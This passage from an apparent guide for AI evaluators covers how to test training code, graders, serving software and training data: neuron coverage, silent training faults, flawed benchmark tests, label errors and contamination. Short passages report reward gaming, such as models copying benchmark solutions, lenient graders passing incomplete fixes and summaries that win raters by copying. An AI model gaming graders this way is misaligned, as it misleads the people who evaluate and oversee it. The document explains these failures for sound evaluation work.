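*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates neuron coverage with a network of six neurons. On one input, four of them have an output above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 67%. Only one has an output above 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 17%. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold the tester picks.

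Other researchers soon refined the idea. One version divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, in which a fuzzer keeps any input that reaches something new and alters it further.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that these methods found faults because they searched for inputs that fool the model, and that high coverage probably had little to do with it. Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the connection directly. They took two standard methods for altering an image so that a model misclassifies it, and added a term to make more neurons activate. Using eight models, they generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage fooled the models more often, looked more natural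 and produced a more even spread of answers.

| Quality of the tests | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Uses natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces an even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. Their "defects" were all deliberately altered images, so the results provide little evidence about coding mistakes. But anyone who uses neuron coverage as evidence of thorough testing has to show that it correlates with something useful, and in this study it rarely did. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar result. Researchers retrained models on inputs that raised coverage, but the models' quality did not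 rise accordingly.

Newer measures also have problems. Kim and colleagues examined one from 2023 called neural coverage, or NLC, which uses variance to measure how widely neurons' outputs spread. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. To prevent such drops, NLC's designers ignored any new test that didn't raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first, because all four tests then count, but 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a large set of test images 20 times, the lowest score for one model was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

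An evaluator can reasonably ask for code coverage of the five programs, mainly to find untested parts. The evaluator should give little weight to a developer's neuron coverage figure.

### The ML Test Score

Individual tests do not show whether a developer tests its whole system regularly. Breck and colleagues wrote a checklist to measure this, with 28 tests split evenly into four parts. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four parts' totals.

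Here is how the cleaning robot's developer might do:

| Part | Two of its seven tests | Robot's points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Written expectations for the inputs; tests of all code that creates them | 5 |
| Model development | Code review of every model's specification; good enough results on each important group of inputs | 4 |
| Infrastructure | Reproducible training; a quick way back to an earlier model | 6 |
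| Monitoring | The same input values in training and in use; an alarm for impossible numbers | 1 |

The average is 4, which on the group's scale would mean strong automated testing, suitable for critical systems. The actual score is the minimum, 1, which means the system may have serious holes in its reliability. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four parts important and wanted teams to work on every part to raise their score. Strong infrastructure would not help the robot's owner much if nobody noticed that the robot had begun to misread the floor. The group acknowledges that good work on one part may not change the score at all.

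The Google interviews suggest that such a checklist is useful even to experienced engineers. None of the 28 tests was used by more than 80% of the teams. One team realised during its interview that it could not have detected poor predictions confined to a single country.

The score has limits for a third-party evaluator. Teams earn points for running tests, however weak the tests are, so the score would work better alongside a mutation score. Breck and colleagues designed it mainly for systems that learn from labelled examples and retrain continuously, such as those that predict ad clicks. It has no separate test for a grader or for a layer that turns text into movement. They also left out general software practices, such as good unit test coverage, so an evaluator would have to check those separately.

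### When models write most of the code

One of the 28 tests requires code review, in which somebody other than the programmer reads a change before it is added to the system. This practice is harder to maintain now that AI writes much of the code in some companies. Google's 2025 DORA report on software development put adoption of AI coding tools at 90%, although developers using them may still write most of their code by hand.

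He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized software company through this shift. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that he wanted each engineer to complete twice as many code changes within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

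The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also became longer, rising from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
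| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. AI-written changes were at least as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, so people were reviewing a smaller share of the code in general.

The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, whereas we would expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more bugs through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. These measures would also miss a swapped reward until someone noticed it, because engineers only reverse a change once they know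 something is wrong.

This is one company that spent freely on AI tools, and it sells customer-support software rather than training frontier models. AI developers may review their training code more carefully than this company reviews its product. But when a developer says "we review all our code", an evaluator should now ask who or what does the reviewing.

If the same AI model writes both the grader and its unit tests, both may contain the same mistake about the reward, and the tests will pass despite it. Two versions of a program from the same model may also share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are correct. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing some properties and metamorphic tests themselves, from a description of what the system should do, and by planting bugs to see whether the developer's tests catch them.

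Neither evaluators nor developers have time to read all the code. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep a record of the code that people no longer read. An evaluator could ask for that record and start with any part of the grader or the movement layer listed there.

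## Faults in training and scoring code that raise no error

If a programmer swaps the two terms of the cleaning robot's reward, the code still runs without an error. Silent faults like this also occur in ordinary programs, but they are especially hard to notice in learned systems because training adapts the model to the code around it. If the data pipeline delivers blurred photographs, the model learns to recognise blurred floors. It performs worse than it should, but its answers still look plausible and nobody has a correct version to compare them with.

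Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. Users' code and the software frameworks they used each caused 32% of the errors. Mathematical routines and hardware caused 12% each, and compilers caused 8%. In one case, a user's program resized images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224. This slowed training, but the accuracy and the loss (a measure of the model's error during training) kept changing, so the run did not look broken.

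A larger case occurred in 2022, when Hugging Face was training the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 chips. The model was too big for one chip, so engineers split most of its layers across several chips and put identical copies of a few small layers on each. A bug in a software library limited the size of updates to the copied layers on the first chip only, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

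### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a real case at OpenAI that resembles the robot's swapped reward. The researchers were training a language model to continue stories in a positive way. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from natural text.

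Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the researchers report that the model therefore optimised for negative sentiment while still writing natural language. The researchers had instructed people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the story's opening.

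The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that anyone rating the text should have been able to stop the training, as workers can on a Toyota assembly line. A unit test with one good and one bad continuation might also have caught the bug before training started.

### Three faults in serving Claude

A correctly trained model can give bad answers if the software that serves it to users is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

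| Fault | Mechanism | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration made unsuitable words or characters probable, such as Thai script in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for about nine |
| Missing words | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for some requests to two other models |

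The wrong-server fault got worse when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had much worse service than others.

In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable word on one type of chip when it was set to choose words without randomness, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the code that ran at different numerical precision and could produce different results for which word was most probable. In August 2025 they fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. This bug appeared or disappeared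 depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked outputs by hand and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users started complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month.

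Accurate test results for Sonnet 4 from July could therefore have been wrong for some users in August. Something similar happened in 2026, when three changes to the product around the model made Claude Code worse even though the model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

### Chips that miscalculate

Even correct code can produce wrong results if a chip makes arithmetic errors without reporting them. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google estimated that it happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

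*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines how such errors affect a model. The researchers obtained 15 faulty servers that a cloud provider had removed from use, paired each with a healthy server, and trained the same model on both. Their software fixed the order of the calculations, so any difference between the two runs had to come from the hardware.

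When models were trained from scratch, the loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the models' weights gradually drifted apart. The errors at each step were small. In the worst case, the error in the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, was 5.1% of the gradient's size.

The group also fine-tuned an existing model on quiz questions. On one reading-comprehension quiz, the model trained on the healthy server scored 90.79%, and most of the models trained on faulty servers did about as well. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training examples had been reshuffled. But one faulty server produced a model that scored zero, because the model's loss jumped near the end of training. Other models had similar jumps earlier and recovered. Most corruption in this study did little harm, but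 the loss gave no warning before it jumped.

Faulty chips are also hard to find in advance. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of training at ByteDance, found that chips can pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training data. Its diagnostic system instead replays the exact computation and data that caused a failure, and has dealt with 40 incidents. Another approach is to repeat suspicious work during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that recomputing the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful limited the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protection that adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both groups used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so the added running time and the benefit at frontier scale remain uncertain.

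### Learning rules from healthy runs

Developers mostly monitor a training run by its loss and accuracy. In a March talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) still described these signals as coarse, noisy and of little help in finding many errors. Their alternative is TrainCheck, a tool that Jiang and colleagues built after studying the 88 errors. It looks for violations of invariants, rules that should hold throughout training.

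Writing these rules by hand would take too long, so TrainCheck infers them from programs that work:

1. It records a healthy training run, including which functions the program calls and how the model's weights change.
2. It fills in general templates to create candidate rules. One template is that two values always stay equal, and another is that one function call always comes before another.
3. It compares each candidate with the recording and separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails.
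4. It looks for a condition that distinguishes the two groups. If it finds one, it keeps the rule with that condition attached. Otherwise it discards the rule.
5. During a new run, it checks the rules whenever their conditions apply and reports any violation.

The BLOOM bug shows why the conditions matter. The candidate rule "weights are equal on different chips" fails for most of the model because most layers are split between chips. In the recording, it failed 38 times for every time it held, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. Using only two chips, TrainCheck found that the rule always held for layers that the software had marked as copied, and this narrower rule exposes the bug.

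Jiang and colleagues then reproduced 20 real silent errors, including BLOOM's. TrainCheck caught 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and similar signals together caught two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed a bug that ended training too early and another that saved an incomplete copy of the model. It also helped find six bugs whose causes nobody had reported before.

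False alarms were rare in programs without known bugs, at under 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs. In one faulty program, however, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were false alarms, though the group found them easy to dismiss. Checking 100 rules usually slowed realistic training jobs by less than 2%.

TrainCheck can only learn rules about features that its healthy examples use, and it can't inspect code written in lower-level languages. It would probably miss the robot's swapped reward, because the program would still call every function in the right order, update every weight and keep all the copies equal while it trained the robot to spread dirt. None of the 20 reproduced errors involved a reward, so the good result is little evidence of how well TrainCheck detects faulty graders.

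### Tests that reject correct answers

The best evidence about faulty graders comes from coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a fix. The grader is a set of hidden tests that check whether the fix is correct.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

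- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how the model wrote its fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

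The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, and 362 problems were not audited. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

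Some of these tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The best models also seem to have passed some of the broken tasks. They had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must have been both broken and passed.

OpenAI conducted both audits itself, and it has some interest in finding that the benchmarks are at fault for its own models' remaining failures. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives some independent support. It describes an outsider's audit of the full set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it does not include lenient tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular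 AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Faulty graders can also affect safety tests. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could make gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, dangerous by fine-tuning it. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. This test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the expert baseline. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

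### When a faulty grader trains the model

A bad test in a benchmark gives a model the wrong score on one task. In reinforcement learning, the score is used as the reward, so the same flaw also affects what the model learns.

If the robot's grader measures dirt only in the middle of the room, a robot that sweeps everything to the edges gets full reward, and training makes that behavior more likely. A coding test that passes an incomplete fix has the same flaw. A grader can also be too strict. If it accepts only one route across the floor, a robot that finds a better route gets no reward, and training makes that route less likely. Similarly, a coding test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention rewards models for guessing or remembering what the original programmer wrote. A developer that builds training tasks from old software projects, as these benchmarks do, would probably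 introduce the same flaws.

The 2019 OpenAI work includes a real example, although the graders were people. The researchers also trained models to summarise articles and online posts. They told raters to penalise inaccurate and repetitive summaries, but not copied ones. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for online posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for posts and 84% for articles, so training looked highly successful by their scores. The researchers suspect that some raters saved time by mainly checking whether a summary copied its source, since copied sentences are usually accurate.

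### A procedure for an evaluator

An evaluator with access to the code can start by rerunning a small training job. The developer should use the same random numbers and order of calculations each time, so that two healthy runs give the same result. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study finds faulty servers in a similar way, by comparing a short training run with stored correct results. A small job can miss faults that appear only on many chips or with particular data. But it can still be informative, since all the TrainCheck rules that Jiang and colleagues evaluated came from runs of at most 100 steps on at most four chips.

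The evaluator can apply mutation testing to the developer's checks by planting silent faults in a copy of the training code. *torchtest2* (2026) assesses bug-finding tools in the same way. The evaluator should choose the faults without telling the people who monitor the run. The faults should include a swapped reward and an error in how the model updates its weights, because a tool that catches one may miss the other. The same checks also need to run on the unaltered code, because an alarm that sounds on both versions is not evidence that the checks detected the planted fault.

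The evaluator should then check a sample of graded outputs by hand, taken from several points in training. The sample should include both high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, since a grader can be too lenient or too strict. If the grader is wrong on 5% of outputs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong on 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. These sample sizes are enough only if the reader recognises every error, which is optimistic for difficult tasks, given that OpenAI needed five engineers per task. An error as obvious as the reversed sentiment reward would show up in a handful of outputs.

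Finally, the evaluator can send the same prompts to the tested model and to the service that customers use. Because models choose words partly at random, it is better to compare many answers, or next-word probabilities if the developer provides them. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an evaluator needs about 375 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and many more to distinguish slightly worse answers from ordinary variation. The requests should be separate conversations, since follow-up messages may stay on one server, and should cover every product and type of hardware in the evaluator's report. A single comparison before release would have missed all three of Anthropic's 2025 faults, so the evaluator should repeat it after changes to the serving software. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

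## Errors, gaps and leaks in training data

Even when the training code has no bugs, a model learns whatever its examples contain, including floor labels that a careless contractor got wrong. An evaluator therefore has to examine the examples too. A robot may be trained on a few thousand examples, and a language model on trillions of words.

"Good data" is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into six properties that an evaluator can measure.

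| Property | A way to measure it | Failure in the robot's data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Share of a random sample that careful reviewers would relabel | Oiled wood marked as vinyl |
| Coverage of the intended use | Share of expected situations with enough examples | No photographs of offices at night |
| Few duplicates | Share of examples that nearly match another example | 5,000 pictures of one corridor |
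| Consistency | How often two labellers agree on the same example | One labeller calls laminate "wood", another "vinyl" |
| Provenance | Share of examples with a recorded source and history | A folder of photographs that nobody can trace |
| Separation from test data | Share of test examples with a copy or close variant in the training data | Test photographs from the same rooms as the training ones |

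Duplicates give one corridor too much weight in training, and they can also inflate the robot's test score. If the photographs are frames from a video, neighbouring frames look almost identical, and a random split puts near-copies in both the training set and the test set. The robot then scores well on floors it has effectively seen before. Splitting the data by building instead of by photograph avoids this.

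Coverage depends on what the system is for. A dataset of offices may cover office cleaning well but factory cleaning hardly at all, so an evaluator needs a written statement of the intended use before measuring coverage.

### ISO/IEC 5259 and Article 10

The two main official lists of data requirements are the ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards and Article 10 of the EU AI Act.

CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of the first part, defines data quality as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specified context". The developer therefore sets its own bar, and an evaluator should read the requirements before asking whether the data meets them. The series has six parts:

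- Part 1 defines the terms and describes the life cycle of data, from the first idea to disposal.
- Part 2 lists quality characteristics and ways to measure and report them.
- Part 3 sets requirements for a process that maintains and improves quality, but leaves the detailed methods and measurements to the organisation.
- Part 4 gives guidelines for preparing training and evaluation data, including labelling, and covers reinforcement learning.
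- Part 5 helps a company's governing body oversee this work.
- Part 6 describes how to present the measurements visually.

Part 2 is the most useful for a technical check. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025* (2025) lists 23 data quality characteristics. Some of them, such as portability and recoverability, have more to do with the storage system than with what a model learns. According to ISO (2024), organisations may extend or modify the quality model. A claim to follow ISO/IEC 5259 therefore means little unless the developer says which characteristics it measured and what results it would have rejected.

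For high-risk AI systems, the amended text of Article 10 on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers have to manage how they collect, label and clean data, state what they assume the data measures, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data. The quality criteria also cover labels, according to Recital 67, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*.

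| Property | Closest characteristics in ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Accuracy | As free of errors as possible |
| Coverage | Completeness, representativeness, diversity, balance | Representative and complete for the purpose and setting |
| Few duplicates | Similarity, probably | Not mentioned |
| Consistency | Consistency | Not mentioned |
| Provenance | Traceability, credibility | Origin of the data and how the developer collected it |
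| Separation from test data | None by name | Not mentioned |

Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, and neither list mentions separating training data from test data. A draft European standard, prEN 18284, may fill both gaps. It will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, outlined a draft that included the "semantic independence of testing data". Presumably this would rule out test questions that reword training examples. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standard as under development in July 2026.

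Article 10 does not apply yet either. Developers of high-risk systems originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply, but the EU postponed the deadline through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Cooley says this law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A cleaning robot would probably fall under the later date, if it counts as high-risk. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

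### How confident learning finds wrong labels

Nobody can recheck a million floor photographs by hand. Confident learning is a method for choosing which ones to recheck, by finding labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. It has five steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and use it to predict the rest. Repeat with different parts until every photograph has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Otherwise the model might simply repeat a wrong label it had memorised.
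2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for wood is the average probability of wood that the model gives to photographs labelled "wood".
3. Count the photographs in a matrix, with the given label in the rows and the confidently predicted class in the columns. A photograph counts only if a class reaches its threshold. If several do, the most probable one counts.
4. Scale each row to the actual number of photographs with that label. The share outside the diagonal is the estimated share of wrong labels.
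5. Rank the photographs by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the probability of the most likely alternative. The lowest margins are the most suspicious. If step 4 estimates 50 errors, send the 50 lowest to human reviewers.

In an example with six photographs, the threshold for wood is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.80, and the threshold for vinyl is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.60.

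| Photograph | Label | Probability of wood | Probability of vinyl | Confident prediction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wood | 0.95 | 0.05 | Wood | 0.90 |
| B | Wood | 0.90 | 0.10 | Wood | 0.80 |
| C | Wood | 0.55 | 0.45 | None | 0.10 |
| D | Vinyl | 0.10 | 0.90 | Vinyl | 0.80 |
| E | Vinyl | 0.20 | 0.80 | Vinyl | 0.60 |
| F | Vinyl | 0.90 | 0.10 | Wood | −0.80 |

These predictions give the following count matrix:

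| Given label | Confidently wood | Confidently vinyl |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 2 | 0 |
| Vinyl | 1 | 2 |

Three photographs are labelled "wood", but the top row includes only two because C reached neither threshold. Scaling changes the 2 to a 3 and leaves the bottom row unchanged. One photograph in six is now off the diagonal, so the estimated number of errors is one, and F has the lowest margin.

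Each class has its own threshold because models are often more confident about some classes than others. If the model rarely gave vinyl a probability above 0.7, a single threshold of 0.8 would miss almost every vinyl floor mislabelled as "wood".

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The contractor's mistake breaks this assumption because it affects oiled wood but not other wood. If he mislabelled only a few oiled floors, the model can still learn from the rest and flag the exceptions. If he mislabelled all of them, the model learns to label oiled wood as vinyl, so its predictions agree with the labels and nothing looks suspicious. To catch an error like this, an evaluator needs a second opinion from outside the dataset, for example from another contractor who visits some of the floors.

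### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example to five online workers and counted an error if fewer than three agreed with the original label. For two very large datasets, they checked only a sample. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples they saw, so about half were false alarms. One false alarm was a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labeled as an airplane.

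The group estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors (5.8%) in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set.

These are minimum figures because the workers saw only the flagged examples. Experts later examined a sample of ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. The group concluded that nearly 20% of ImageNet labels might be wrong. In more than half of the errors among unflagged pictures, however, both the given label and the model's alternative fitted, so many of these labels are incomplete rather than false.

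The group compared 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that correcting the labels barely changed the models' overall ranking. The ranking changed dramatically, however, on only the pictures whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first of 34 on these pictures with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The group suggests that larger models may learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely, and calculates that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

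Part of this reversal may come from how the group found the errors. It used a ResNet-50 to flag suspected label errors in ImageNet, and the corrected pictures are those where people agreed with that model's guess. Related models would naturally do well on these pictures, and ResNet-50 itself came second. The group also leaves open whether large models overfit to errors in the training set or the validation set.

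If a few percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, an evaluator can probably still tell which of two systems is better. The errors matter more when a developer claims a specific accuracy. If 5.8% of the labels are wrong, a flawless system could score as low as 94.2%, and a system that scores higher may have learned the labellers' mistakes. With noisier data, such as a company's own records, the ranking of the two systems may also be unreliable.

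### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, makes a model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can search the training data for test material if they have access to it, and otherwise have to look for signs that the model has memorised the test.

| Method | Access it needs | How it can miss contamination |
|---|---|---|
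| Search for runs of identical words | Training data | Someone reworded or translated the question |
| Search for passages with similar meaning | Training data | The similarity threshold is too strict |
| Search for a canary, a unique string that the test's publisher put in every file | Training data | Someone copied the questions without the string |
| Give the start of a question and see whether the model completes it | Questions and answers | The model learned the answer but cannot recite the question, or a filter blocks recitation |
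| Check whether the model finds the test unusually predictable | Probabilities of words | The model saw the test once, early in training |
| Compare the score with one on new questions | Questions and answers | The new questions are easier, which hides the gap |

The word search is the simplest method, but it can miss test questions that have been slightly reworded. Suppose an evaluator looks for any five consecutive words that appear in both the test and the training data. "A robot stands beside a wet socket" and "Beside a wet socket stands a robot" mean the same thing, but their longest shared run is four words. Searching for four words would catch this pair, but would also flag many ordinary phrases. A match isn't always contamination. If a question quotes a well-known law, the training data may contain the law without the question or its answer.

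Predictability is hard to interpret because some text is easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the order of a test's questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the test should not tend to assign it a higher probability than other orders. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the whole test in its published order, then shuffles the questions 99 times and measures again each time. If the model was not trained on the test, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. The method misses contamination if the training data contained the questions in a different order or only a few of them.

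Finding no leaked test questions is weak evidence that none leaked, especially if the evaluator can't see the training data. An evaluator with access to the data can combine several search methods. An evaluator without access can write new questions, as difficult as the old ones, after the developer has stopped collecting data. These questions stay new only for a while, because the developer may record whatever the evaluator sends to its model and train on it.

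### Web text, human ratings and robot demonstrations

The six properties apply to every kind of training data, but the checks differ a lot. Someone could verify the label on a photograph of a floor by visiting the building. Most web pages in a language model's training data have no labels, so confident learning can't be used to check them. An evaluator would look at where the pages came from, how much of each language and subject they contain, how many are copies, and what the developer's filters removed. The evaluator would also read some of the removed pages, because a filter against violent content could also remove safety instructions, leaving a gap that nobody would notice in the remaining text.

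A random sample of web text can reveal common problems but will probably miss rare ones. If one page in 100 is garbled, a sample of 300 pages has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If one page in a million contains a test answer, an evaluator would need to read about three million pages for the same chance of finding one. Finding rare problems therefore requires a targeted search, and the evaluator has to know roughly what to look for.

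Preference ratings record which of two answers a person liked better, and often no rating is objectively correct. Two honest people may disagree about whether a short reply is better than a thorough one, and a method that looks for wrong labels could remove the minority's opinion as a mistake. Evaluators can measure how much raters agree beyond chance. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by guessing, their agreement is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. But agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are good. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, raters mostly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences. Evaluators should therefore also read the raters' instructions and find out how much time they had for each pair.

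In a robot demonstration, a person steers the robot through a task while it records its camera images and movements. The robot can complete the task even if the recording is bad for training. For example, if the clocks of the camera and the wheels differ by half a second, every image is paired with the wrong movement. Good demonstrations can also conflict with each other. If half the demonstrators go left around a table and half go right, a simple policy that averages their movements will drive into the table.

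Some researchers judge demonstrations by their effect on the trained robot. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered a robot's success in a set of trial runs. It uses influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one example had more or less weight, to avoid retraining the robot once for every demonstration. It then uses these estimates to discard harmful demonstrations and choose useful new ones. On simulated tasks, policies trained on a selected minority of the demonstrations performed very well.

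Such a ranking can mislead a safety evaluator because it depends on the trial runs. A demonstration of the robot stopping in front of a wet socket would look useless if none of the runs included a socket, and might look harmful because stopping takes time. An evaluator should therefore ask what a developer discarded and which situations were in the trial runs behind that decision.

### What developers disclose about their data

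Outsiders can do few of these checks because developers publish little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tend to publish test results, but the index identifies reporting of overlap between training and test data as one of the weak points, so readers often see test scores without any information about contamination.

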